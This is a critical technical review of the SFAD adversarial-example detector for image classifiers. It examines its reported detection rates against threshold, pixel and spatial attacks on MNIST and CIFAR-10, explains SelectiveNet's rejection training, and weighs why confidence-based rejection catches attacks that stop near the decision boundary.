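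|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, threshold | 77.6% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 82% |
| MNIST, pixel | 74.6% | 85.8% | 99.8% | 81% |
| MNIST, spatial | 22.0% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, threshold | 11.3% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 11.4% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, spatial | 52.6% | 72.5% | 92.8% | 54% |

On CIFAR-10, counting the failures makes little difference for threshold and pixel attacks, because few failures occurred. It makes a much larger difference for spatial attacks. When all the transformed images are counted, the share caught by confidence falls from 88% to 68%, by the selective score from 60% to 45%, and by mismatch from 54% to 32%.

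The headline figures are higher than any of these because Aldahdooh and colleagues also count as successes the altered images that SFAD accepted and the classifier labelled correctly. For spatial attacks on CIFAR-10, SFAD rejected 72.5% of all the transformed images, and the classifier correctly labelled another 24.0% that SFAD accepted, which gives 96.6%. That is a reasonable measure of how often the whole system avoids an error, but not a detection rate.

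SFAD rejected 54% of the transformed CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, about five times its 10.9% rate on clean images. It seems to respond partly to the transformation itself, whether or not the label is wrong. This matters most for rotation, because people often take photographs at a slight angle. A system that receives many tilted images would therefore have a false positive rate much higher than 10.9%.

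On MNIST, failed threshold attacks also disturbed the features. The reported figures imply that the fourth classifier disagreed with the attacked classifier on about 30% of the images that the attacked classifier still labelled correctly. Such disagreement is probably rare on clean digits, because both classifiers label almost all of them correctly.

### What counts as a successful attack

The results may include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. In the CIFAR-10 results, the number of "successful" attacks matches the number of all images misclassified after the attack. For spatial attacks, for example, the classifier misclassified 47.4% of the images. SFAD rejected misclassified images equal to 44.0% of the total, and 44.0 divided by 47.4 is the reported 92.8%.

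If Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked the whole test set, these successes would include images the classifier already got wrong before the attack. The CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 10.9% of clean images, so such images could make up as much as 23% of the successful spatial attacks (10.9 out of 47.4). Classifiers tend to be less confident on images they get wrong, so including them probably makes the detector look better. The effect should be smaller for threshold and pixel attacks, where almost 89% of the images were misclassified.

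### Whether the selective score beats random rejection

The selective score's 11% on CIFAR-10 means little without its false positive rate, and Aldahdooh and colleagues report that rate only for all three signals combined. Any clean image that the selective score rejects counts towards the combined rate, so the score's own rate on CIFAR-10 can be at most 10.9%.

The published figures don't show whether the selective score's 10.9% detection rate for threshold attacks is better than chance. It would be no better if the score also rejected 10.9% of clean images, but if the score rejected only 3% of them, it would be more than three times as likely to reject a successful threshold attack as a clean image.

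The selective score is clearly better than chance at detecting spatial attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detects 60% of them, which is at least 5.5 times its false positive rate.

A separate experiment gives a better estimate of the selective score's false positive rate on MNIST. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested SFAD on images from a weak PGD attack computed on another network, which should affect SFAD much as clean images do. The selective score rejected 11.6% of them, confidence 4.1% and mismatch 0.5%, and the combined rate was 13.6%. Most false positives on MNIST therefore probably come from the selective score, so its own rate is probably not far below the combined false positive rate of 10.8%. The selective score caught 26% of successful threshold attacks, perhaps two and a half to three times its false positive rate, so it seems to do better than chance on MNIST.

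Reporting each signal's rejection rate on the same clean images would settle the question for both datasets.

### Conflicting attack settings

It is unclear how much the threshold and pixel attacks were allowed to change. One 2021 version of the paper gives the limit, th, as 10 on MNIST and "8 and 30" on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 values may be a copying error, because the next sentence gives the same two numbers as the shift and rotation limits for the spatial attack. The settings table in the journal version gives a limit of ten pixels for the pixel attack on MNIST. For the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and the threshold attack on both datasets, the table instead specifies a search for the smallest limit that works. The results by signal are the same in both versions, so only the description seems to have changed.

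Neither description fits the threshold attack's results on MNIST. A limit of 10 is about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale. In the same paper, white-box PGD with a limit of 0.05 left the classifier's accuracy at 95.2%, so a black-box attack with a smaller limit should not have reduced it to 77.6%. But if the program kept raising the limit until it succeeded, the attack should have fooled the classifier on far more than 22% of the images. The search may have stopped early, or the software may have used a different scale.

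Searching for the smallest limit favours the confidence signal. *ADDMU*, a study of attacks on text classifiers, found that existing detectors relied heavily on adversarial examples being close to the decision boundary, as they are in common attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. The detectors did worse than random guessing on examples farther from the boundary. Image detectors may behave differently, but a test with fixed limits and a high target confidence would show whether SFAD has the same weakness.

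### Nearly identical results for two different attacks

On CIFAR-10, each signal's detection rates for the threshold and pixel attacks differed by less than 0.3 percentage points, and so did the classifier's accuracy under the two attacks. With almost 9,000 successful attacks of each kind, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

That is surprising for attacks that alter images so differently. One possible explanation is that both searches stop just past the decision boundary, where the detector's classifiers are about equally unsure about the features however the pixels were changed. Another is a software or configuration error that made the two sets of images more alike than intended. The MNIST results differ a little more, with the classifier 77.6% accurate under the threshold attack and 74.6% under the pixel attack, so the two sets were probably not identical.

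Counting the altered pixels and measuring the largest change in each set would show whether the attacks respected their different limits. Without that check, the two rows for each dataset are better treated as one result than two independent results.

### A weak spatial attack

The SFAD experiment's spatial attack on CIFAR-10 was much less effective than Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, although both allowed rotations of up to 30°. The SFAD attack left accuracy at 52.6%, while the grid search reduced it to 2.8%. The SFAD figure is closer to the 60.9% that Engstrom and colleagues measured after a single random transformation.

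The shift limits were probably similar in both papers, so they do not explain the gap. Engstrom and colleagues allowed three pixels. Aldahdooh and colleagues give limits of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for MNIST without stating a unit. These are probably percentages, which would be just under three pixels in both cases, since ten pixels would be more than a third of the width of an MNIST image. A more likely explanation is that the software chose one rotation and shift for the whole set, instead of finding the worst combination for each image.

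The detection rates for spatial attacks may therefore not apply to an attack that searches separately for each image. Such a search would fool the classifier on many more images, some after only a slight rotation, and SFAD might accept more of these.

On MNIST, the rotation limit was 60°, twice what Engstrom and colleagues allowed. A digit turned that far resembles almost nothing in the training set, which may be one reason the selective score caught 88% of the successful attacks.

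### Small networks and later tests

The attacked networks were small: a six-layer MNIST classifier with 98.7% accuracy and an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 89.1% accuracy. Most of the undefended convolutional networks that Kotyan and Vargas attacked were more accurate on CIFAR-10, up to 95.1%. SFAD uses the attacked network's features, so its results could change with the architecture. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe SFAD as a prototype and leave the best choice of layers to future work.

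They varied the number of layers. Using more than one layer helped against threshold and pixel attacks on both datasets, and against every tested attack on CIFAR-10. This suggests that earlier layers contain useful evidence that the last layer lacks.

One 2021 version of the paper also tests SFAD on a small ImageNet subset with a larger network, a version of ResNet-50, but only against white-box attacks. About 80% of the images altered by FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, were either rejected by SFAD or still classified correctly, compared with 65% for PGD. Aldahdooh and colleagues caution that the subset was too small to train the detector properly, so these results give little indication of how SFAD would perform against the three black-box attacks on large photographs.

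In their later review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested SFAD again on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes). They again assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. All three designers of SFAD are among the review's authors, so it is a useful extension but not an independent replication. In the review's summary of earlier results, SFAD's average detection rate against white-box attacks is 90–100% on MNIST but only 70–79% on CIFAR-10.

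SFAD's false positive rate of almost 11% is also far above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner recommend. Aldahdooh and colleagues tried lower rates on MNIST with white-box attacks. At a 2% rate, their combined measure fell by up to 4 percentage points for most attacks, but by much more for strong PGD attacks, which SFAD detects mainly through the selective score. They report no such results for CIFAR-10 or for the three black-box attacks.

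### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors have often failed against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner, for example, defeated all ten detectors they tested. Aldahdooh and colleagues argue that SFAD would be much harder to defeat because an attacker has to evade three signals at once. They left testing this to future work, and they acknowledge in the journal version that SFAD would do worse if an attacker fooled both the classifier and the detector.

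Having three signals helps less if one of them accounts for most of the detections. An informed attacker would need to raise the fourth classifier's confidence in the wrong label, which would also tend to remove any mismatch. For threshold and pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, the selective score accepted 89% of the successful attack images even though the attacker wasn't trying to fool it.

White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 can make the fourth classifier confidently wrong. Averaged over five limits, PGD made it give the same wrong label as the attacked classifier on 99.7% of successful attacks, and the combined detector caught only 65%. Aldahdooh and colleagues also used an attack designed to produce high confidence in the wrong label. According to one 2021 version of their paper, SFAD caught almost all of the successful attacks on MNIST but only 40% on CIFAR-10. Neither attack was designed to evade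 SFAD.

A black-box attacker does not have the gradients that these attacks use, but can still change the search objective, as Su and colleagues did in their high-confidence five-pixel attack. A simple next test would be to run SFAD on such images, which an attacker could make without knowing that the detector exists.

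## Why small changes pass the selective check

On CIFAR-10, SFAD's selective score rejected only 11% of the successful threshold and pixel attacks, while its confidence signal rejected 93%. Aldahdooh and colleagues say the first figure is low because these attacks leave an image close to a clean one. This explanation doesn't fit other results in the same paper, where the selective score also missed heavily altered images and did better on an attack that makes the smallest change it can find.

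### How SelectiveNet learns to reject images

The selective score comes from SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), a network that can decline to classify an image. Its shared layers feed three outputs, called heads. The prediction head gives the class probabilities. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the network accepts the image only if g is above a cut-off, 0.5 by default. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but is used only during training.

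For m images with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₘ and selection values g₁ to gₘ, two quantities matter:

coverage = (g₁ + … + gₘ) / m

selective risk = (ℓ₁g₁ + … + ℓₘgₘ) / (g₁ + … + gₘ)

If every g is 0 or 1, coverage is the share of images that the network accepts, and selective risk is its average loss on those images. A network could get a very low risk by accepting only its easiest image, so the designer sets a target coverage c. Training then minimises

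selective risk + λ × max(0, c − coverage)²

Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32. The penalty is zero when coverage reaches the target and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. A shortfall of 0.1 adds 0.32 to the loss, and a shortfall of 0.2 adds 1.28.

The full training loss is the average of this loss and the auxiliary head's ordinary loss, which counts every image. Without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on a subset of the training images before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong subset.

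The share of new images that the network accepts, called its coverage, can differ from the target. A CIFAR-10 network trained for 70% coverage accepted 77% of the test images, and one trained for 95% accepted 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by choosing a new cut-off on separate images, which don't need labels. According to their formula, with 5,000 such images the coverage falls within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

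### A five-image example

Suppose the target coverage is 0.8 and the prediction head's losses on five training images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 2.2. The last loss means the correct label got a probability of only 0.11. The table compares four sets of selection values.

| Selection values | Coverage | Selective risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
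| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Rejecting the fifth image gives the lowest total. Rejecting the fourth as well would lower the risk slightly, but the penalty for missing the target is much larger than the gain. The last row is typical of a network partway through training, when the selection values are still between 0 and 1. Lowering the fifth value and raising the others would reduce its total.

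The selection head is therefore trained only on clean images, and learns to reject those that the prediction head would probably get wrong. The loss does not reward rejecting an image for being unusual. Training pushes the selection head to accept a strange photograph of a cat if the network confidently labels it correctly, and to reject an ordinary photograph if the network gets it wrong. Aldahdooh and colleagues nevertheless describe SelectiveNet as a way of rejecting anomalies, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and treat adversarial examples as a special kind of anomaly.

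SelectiveNet is good at rejecting clean images that it would misclassify. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 6.79% of all test images but only 0.86% of those it accepted at 80% coverage. An ordinary network that rejected its least confident predictions had an error rate of 1.05% at the same coverage.

### The argument from closeness

Aldahdooh and colleagues give their explanation in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument is:

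1. Threshold and pixel attacks change an image only slightly.
2. The altered image therefore lies close to clean images.
3. The selection heads accept images that lie close to clean ones.
4. They therefore accept the altered images.

The threshold attack makes small changes, shifting each colour value by a few steps. The pixel attack's changes are small only in the number of pixels altered, because each of those pixels can change by a large amount.

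A small pixel change doesn't show that an image's features are close to those of clean images, and the selection head receives only features, never pixels. The propagation maps showed how far a one-pixel change can spread through those features. Aldahdooh and colleagues write that the black-box attacks change the features significantly, and they give this as the reason the confidence signal works. In the next sentence, they attribute the selective score's failure to the adversarial examples being "so close to clean samples".

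SFAD's fourth classifier computes both its confidence and its own selective score from the small classifiers' 30 probabilities. For 93% of the successful threshold attacks on CIFAR-10, these probabilities were unusual enough to push the confidence below its cut-off. The selective score usually missed these attacks, even though it is computed from the same probabilities.

The attacks may change the features in ways that affect the class probabilities but not the selective score. But then calling the images "close" only means that the attacks don't change their selective score, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

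It is also doubtful that selection heads accept whatever resembles clean images, because they are trained to reject some clean images. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 network in two dimensions and found that most of the rejected images formed a central cluster in which the classes overlapped. A selection head can do well on clean images by recognising that cluster, and it might then accept an image outside the cluster, however little that image resembles the training data. The plot is only suggestive, because reducing 512 features to two dimensions distorts the distances between images.

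### Strong noise and minimal changes

FGSM (fast gradient sign method) is a white-box attack that shifts every colour value up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. At size 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale, each value moves by 102 out of 255 unless it reaches the end of the range. The result is far from the clean image, with an L2 distance that can be up to about 5,650, nearly 13 times that of changing one pixel from black to white.

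The table gives Aldahdooh and colleagues' detection rates on CIFAR-10, counting successful attacks only.

| Attack | Selective score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, size 0.05 | 44.7% | 72.6% |
| FGSM, size 0.1 | 54.7% | 87.4% |
| FGSM, size 0.2 | 70.2% | 99.0% |
| FGSM, size 0.4 | 10.2% | 99.99% |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 33.7% | 43.4% |
| PGD, limit 0.4 | 18.7% | 67.7% |
| DeepFool | 39.1% | 86.5% |
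| Threshold | 10.9% | 92.8% |
| Pixel | 10.8% | 93.1% |

Up to size 0.2, the FGSM results fit the closeness argument, since the selective score catches more images as the noise gets stronger. At 0.4, the score's detection rate drops sharply to about the same level as for the threshold and pixel attacks, while the confidence signal catches nearly every image. Raising the limit under PGD also makes the selective score worse at detecting attacks and the confidence signal better.

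The collapse is unlikely to be a misprint, because it also appeared when Aldahdooh and colleagues computed FGSM noise on two substitute networks and ran SFAD on the resulting images. As the noise size rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of all altered images that the selective score rejected fell from 77% to 6% for one substitute and from 61% to 23% for the other. These tests used the same trained detector, so the effect could be a quirk of one training run. Retraining the detector from a different random start would show whether it is.

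Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that very large changes can make an image's features indistinguishable from those of the training images. That may be true of some PGD images, which the confidence signal also missed, but it can't be true of FGSM images at 0.4, because the same signal separated them from clean images almost perfectly.

DeepFool provides evidence that closeness to the original image doesn't explain the misses. It minimises the change, so its images should be about as close to the originals as successful attacks can be. Yet the selective score caught 39% of them on CIFAR-10, more than three times the share it caught from the pixel attack. On MNIST it caught 96%, compared with 26% for the threshold attack and 28% for the pixel attack. The MNIST comparison is less even, because DeepFool fooled the classifier on about 95% of the images and the other two attacks on only about a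 quarter, probably the easiest ones.

So distance from clean images can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute to the misses for threshold and pixel attacks, since the selective score could fail on faint changes and on very strong noise for different reasons. A selection head ends in a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Strong noise can produce features far outside the normal range, and if these push the sigmoid's input upwards, the score will be close to 1. Nothing in the training prevents this, because the training images contain no such features.

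### Errors the score never learned from

A selection head learns from images with a high loss, but a network that fits its training images almost perfectly leaves very few such images. The head may learn to recognise those few and still miss the network's errors on new images, including attacked ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv found that a confidence cut-off chosen to accept 70% of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's training images accepted only 60% of the test images. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes methods that address this gap by training the classifier on half of the data and using the other half to learn where it makes mistakes. SelectiveNet instead trains all its heads on the same images, and SFAD does the same.

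SFAD's small classifiers misclassify some clean test images. Counting how many of these the selective score rejects at its usual cut-offs would help explain why it misses the attacks. If it rejects few, it is a weak predictor of new errors in general. If it rejects most, the threshold and pixel attacks must have some property that ordinary errors lack.

There is other evidence that the learned score may be weaker than plain confidence. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that SelectiveNet did better on CIFAR-100 when the highest class probability replaced its own selective score. SelectiveNet's advantage over ordinary networks may therefore come partly from how it trains the prediction head. A learned score doesn't have to be weak, though. The paper's own method uses class probabilities to guide the selection head during training, and on ImageNet its learned score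 did better than SelectiveNet with class probabilities.

On MNIST, the detection rates of the selective score and confidence differed by more than 70 percentage points on threshold and pixel attacks, but by at most four in all 14 tests against other attacks, including DeepFool, high-confidence attacks and rotation. A generally weak selective score would not explain this pattern, though it would fit the CIFAR-10 results, where the score caught fewer successful attacks than confidence did in every test.

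The selective score on MNIST therefore seems to have performed poorly on those two sets of images in particular. The published settings don't show how strong these attacks were, so the first step would be to regenerate the images with known limits. If the gap remained, the kind of change would be a more likely cause than its size.

### Coverage settings and cut-offs

Aldahdooh and colleagues set the target coverage c to 1 on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. With c = 1, training penalizes any rejection. In the five-image example, rejecting the fifth image would give a total of 0.20 + 1.28 = 1.48, compared with 0.60 for accepting everything. The selection head would therefore learn to accept all five.

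But because the shortfall is squared, rare rejections add only a very small penalty. Take 100 images, of which 99 have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.2. Accepting them all gives a total of 0.121. Rejecting the difficult one lowers the total to about 0.103, which is 0.1 plus a penalty of 32 × 0.01² = 0.0032. Even with c = 1, a selection head can therefore still learn to reject a few images if the training set contains some difficult ones.

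The results don't suggest that c = 1 did much harm either. The selective score did better on MNIST, with c = 1, than on CIFAR-10, with c = 0.9, against both threshold and pixel attacks. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on clean images, the coverage target also made little difference. They adjusted the cut-offs of several CIFAR-10 networks to accept 90% of images. The error rate on accepted images was 2.65% for the network trained for 70% coverage and 2.43% for the one trained for 90%. Training SFAD with several values of c would show whether this setting matters more for detecting attacks, provided the cut-offs were reset each time to reject the same share of clean images.

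The cut-offs may matter more than the training target. If confidence accounted for most of the clean images that SFAD may reject on CIFAR-10, the selective score's cut-off had to be very lenient. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) avoids depending on a single cut-off by measuring a selective classifier's accuracy at every level of coverage. A similar curve for SFAD's selective score would show whether it gives attacked images lower values than clean ones. If it does, a stricter cut-off would catch more of them, but no cut-off can help if both get the same values.

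The small ImageNet test reversed the CIFAR-10 pattern. The selective score rejected between 63% and 81% of all images altered by FGSM, while confidence rejected only 10% to 14%. Even at the smallest attack size, 0.01, which moves each colour value by less than three steps, the selective score rejected 63% of the images. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained this detector in one stage instead of two and had too few images to train it properly. Even so, the result suggests that small changes don't always pass a selective check.

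A direct test of closeness would measure how far each successful adversarial example's features lie from those of the nearest clean images. If the argument is right, the examples that the selective score accepted should be closer than those it rejected, even within a single attack. A second test would add random noise of size 0.4 to clean images. If the selective score accepted those images as readily as the FGSM ones, the cause would be the size of the perturbation rather than the direction set by the gradient.

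### Attacks on the decision to reject

An attacker can also target the accept-or-reject decision without changing the label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the network's confidence on images that it classifies correctly and raise it on those it gets wrong. The attack, called ACE, works as follows:

1. Compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence in the predicted label.
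2. If the label is correct, move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move in the direction that raises confidence.
3. If the label has changed, use a smaller step and try again.

In the black-box version, the attacker gets gradients from a group of other networks and needs only the predicted labels from the target network. The attacker must also know the correct labels, which makes large attacks harder. In one ImageNet test, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong after the strongest attack, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

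ACE also worked on SelectiveNet. Changing the image to affect the class probabilities did more damage than targeting the selection head directly. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the probabilities give better control over how far an image is from the decision boundary. An attacker who targets only the class probabilities may therefore also mislead a detector that relies on a selective score as an extra barrier.

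### Training a classifier to reject attacks

A selective classifier can be trained on attacked images, although SelectiveNet is not. Hosseini (2019), in *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, adds an "outlier" class and trains the network on PGD images of varying strength. The training target for a weakly altered image is the correct label. For a strongly altered image, the network first classifies the image, and the target keeps the probability it gave the correct label and assigns the rest to "outlier". For example, if a strongly altered cat image gets 0.3 for "cat", the target is 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "outlier".

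On CIFAR-10, the network gave the correct label or "outlier" to 52.4% of images under white-box attack and 94.7% under attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network. Its accuracy on clean images was 81.0%. These attacks all had an L-infinity limit, so the results don't cover pixel attacks or rotation.

Hosseini also uses a simple mathematical model to show why rejection can help. Each image has several noisy features that point weakly towards the correct class. The classifier adds up the features and picks the class from the sign of the total. The attacker shifts every feature towards the wrong class. With five features, an average strength of 0.5, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.4, Hosseini's formulas give 87% accuracy on clean images and 59% on attacked ones. If the classifier rejects totals between −1 and 1, its accuracy on clean images falls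 to 75%, but it classifies correctly or rejects 75% of the attacked ones.

Rejection works in this model because many attacked images end up near the decision boundary, where clean images are less common. A small attack can be easier to detect than a large one if the score measures distance from the boundary, but it should be harder to detect if the score measures distance from clean images, as in the closeness argument. SelectiveNet's score does not directly measure either distance.

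### Robust networks that are wrong with confidence

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested networks trained with many forms of adversarial training as selective classifiers. Several of these training methods made networks more accurate under attack but worse at assigning higher uncertainty to their errors than to their correct answers.

In an invented example, two networks classify 100 attacked images, but each returns labels only for the 50 it classifies with the highest confidence. If all 100 images counted, network A would get 50 right and network B would get 55. Among the 50 labels each returns, A has 5 errors and B has 15. B therefore scores higher in an ordinary robustness test, which counts all 100 images, but a system that uses B makes three times as many errors as one that uses A.

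Sournac and colleagues propose a training method, EV-AT, in which the network produces an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 9/11, or 0.82. Evidence of 0.8, 0 and 0 gives it only 1.8/3.8, or 0.47, so a network that produces little evidence can't give any class a high probability. During training, PGD searches for the small change to the image that disturbs the evidence most, and the loss penalises the difference between the evidence for the clean and attacked images.

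The method reportedly balances accuracy and uncertainty better than earlier adversarial training methods. It targets changes within a fixed distance of the clean image, so it doesn't directly train a network to handle large rotations or changes to a few freely chosen pixels.

Some theoretical work aims for much stronger guarantees. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) considers a learner that receives a sequence of inputs chosen by an adversary and may decline to classify any of them. The aim is to allow no misclassifications while limiting the number of refusals. SelectiveNet's training minimises an average over clean images, which doesn't limit errors on the inputs an attacker can find.

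## Why confidence catches many of these attacks

SFAD's confidence rule caught at least 88% of the successful attacks of each kind on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It probably catches threshold and pixel attacks because their search stops soon after the label changes, when the classifier's confidence is still low. Spatial attacks need a different explanation, because rotating or shifting an image can move it to either side of a decision boundary and any distance from it.

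### Rejecting by the highest class probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) present the simplest confidence detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It scores each input by its highest softmax probability and needs no extra training. They tested it on ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs, and left adversarial examples to a separate paper.

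They measured its performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. For error detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen misclassified one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Dataset | Test error | Mean confidence when wrong | AUROC |
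|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The MNIST network was 86% confident on average when it was wrong, so its confidence is a poor estimate of how likely it is to be right. With an average that high, at most 28% of the errors could have had a confidence below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss at least 72% of them. But correct answers usually have even higher confidence, so a much higher cut-off can separate the two groups fairly well.

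Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute overconfidence to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) found that a network that tells vehicles from animals gave scores too close to 0 and 1, and moved them to less extreme values. The corrected scores better match how often the network is right, but they don't necessarily help a detector. If a correction keeps all the confidences in the same order, a cut-off that rejects the same share of clean images will also reject the same attacked ones.

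### From logits to a rejection

In this invented example, a classifier has three classes, and the defender sets the cut-off using ten clean images. Their confidences are 0.64, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A cut-off of 0.75 rejects one of the ten. (A real defender would use thousands of images.)

An attack then changes a cat image in two stages:

| Image | Logits for cat, dog, ship | Probabilities | Result |
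|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | Accepted as "cat" |
| Just past the boundary | 3.4, 3.6, 1.0 | 0.43, 0.53, 0.04 | Rejected |
| Well past the boundary | 3.4, 6.0, 1.0 | 0.07, 0.93, 0.01 | Accepted as "dog" |

For the second row, raising e to the power of each logit gives 29.96, 36.60 and 2.72, which add up to 69.28. The probability of "dog" is 36.60 / 69.28, or 0.53, below the cut-off. In the third row, the attack raises the dog logit by another 2.4, and the detector accepts the wrong label.

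If all but the top two classes have almost no probability, confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between the two highest logits. Reaching 0.75 then takes a gap of 1.1, reaching 0.95 takes 2.9, and reaching 0.99 takes 4.6. If other classes still have some probability, the gap must be larger. A confidence cut-off therefore forces the attacker to push the image some distance past the decision boundary, and a search that stops as soon as the label changes won't do that.

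### Stopping near the boundary

An untargeted threshold or pixel attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, so it doesn't need to widen the gap between the new label's probability and the runner-up's. If the attack program returns the image at that point, "dog" may lead "cat" by only a few percentage points.

How close the image is to the boundary depends on the size of the last step. A threshold attack changes thousands of values by small amounts, so the gap usually grows gradually. A pixel attack can replace one colour with a completely different one, so the probabilities can jump. Su and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct class during successful one-pixel searches. In some searches it fell smoothly, while in others it dropped abruptly from one generation to the next.

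An abrupt drop can carry the image well past the boundary. In the targeted attacks on Kaggle's CIFAR-10 images, the search stopped once confidence in the target class passed 50%, yet the average confidence of successful attacks was between 65% and 79%. In an extreme case, changing one pixel of a dog image could produce any of the nine wrong labels, each with about 100% confidence. The boundary explanation therefore only tends to hold, and it should hold better for threshold attacks than for pixel attacks.

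Su and colleagues list FGSM at 90% to 93% confidence on two of the same network types, while their own attack averaged 54% and 60% on those networks with the original CIFAR-10 images.

On ImageNet, AlexNet's average confidence after the attack was only 22.9%. Su and colleagues describe its output as nearly uniform, but a uniform output over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1%. Low confidence would also be a weaker warning on ImageNet, because AlexNet classified only 57% of the unaltered images correctly and so was probably unsure about many of them too.

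### Reading confidence from a second classifier

SFAD takes its confidence from the detector's fourth classifier, while the attacker's search uses the attacked classifier's probabilities. The detector works from the attacked network's inner features, so an image that is ambiguous between "cat" and "dog" for the attacked classifier is probably often ambiguous for the fourth classifier too, though it need not be.

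On MNIST, the fourth classifier was unsure even when it did not make the same mistake as the attacked classifier. It disagreed with the attacked classifier on 87% of successful threshold attacks and had low confidence on 99%, so it did both on at least 86%.

A confidence-based detector can miss an attacked image even when the image is near the classifier's boundary. Deep neural rejection (DNR) also rejects images with low confidence, using support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on the network's last three layers. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared it with SFAD on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 10.0% for DNR and 10.9% for SFAD. Against DeepFool, which makes the smallest change it can find, DNR detected 30% of attacks and SFAD detected 90%. The images were close to the attacked classifier's boundary in both cases, so the difference must come from how each detector computes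 confidence.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slid a window across images to block out one area at a time. Adversarial examples lost more confidence and changed label more often than clean images did. This is further indirect evidence that they lie near a boundary, where a small change can switch the label. But the window also covers part of the attacker's changes, which could restore the correct label even on an image far past the boundary.

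### Low confidence after failed attacks

If the search gradually lowers the probability of the correct class, attacks that fail should also leave the classifier unsure. The MNIST results fit this. After the threshold attack, the classifier still labelled 77.6% of the images correctly, and the confidence rule rejected 85.5% of all the images. These shares add up to 163.1%, so at least 63.1% of the images were both correctly labelled and rejected.

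This overlap is an inference, since Aldahdooh and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated more precisely from their separate figures for successful attacks. The attack succeeded on 22.4% of the images, and confidence caught 99.2% of those, or 22.2% of the total. The other images it rejected, 63.3% of the total, must have been labelled correctly. Confidence therefore rejected about 82% of the failed attacks, compared with at most 10.8% of clean images.

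Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "7" from 0.99 to 0.55 and raises that of "1" to 0.30, then runs out of attempts. The image is closer to the decision boundary but still labeled correctly, and its confidence of 0.55 is far below that of most clean digits.

The software's documentation doesn't specify what it returns when an attack fails, but the calculation also limits how often it can have returned the original image. Confidence would have rejected originals about as often as other clean images. Even if it rejected every altered image, no more than about a fifth of the failures can have been unaltered.

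These figures don't prove that the boundary is the cause. The detector's classifiers were trained only on clean digits, so faint noise in any direction may lower their confidence. Adding random changes of the same size to clean digits could separate the two explanations. If the confidence check rejected these images as often as the attacked ones, the direction of the search would not matter.

An attacker can also lower confidence on purpose. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that alter the confidence but must keep the predicted label. Against a detector like this one, lowering the confidence could make the system reject images that it would have classified correctly.

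### When a rotated image gets low confidence

Spatial attacks alter the features on which confidence depends, and Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the confidence signal's success to such changes. Because these changes can help the detector as easily as the attacker, they don't by themselves explain why spatial attacks get past a confidence check.

Whether a confidence cut-off catches a misclassified rotated digit depends on how closely its features match the wrong class. A rotated 7 might match several digits slightly and none of them well, with probabilities of 0.35 for "2", 0.30 for "7" and 0.20 for "4". The classifier gets it wrong, but any reasonable cut-off would reject it. At another angle, the strokes might be just as unusual for a 7 but activate the same filters as a typical 4, and the classifier could give "4" a probability of 0.96.

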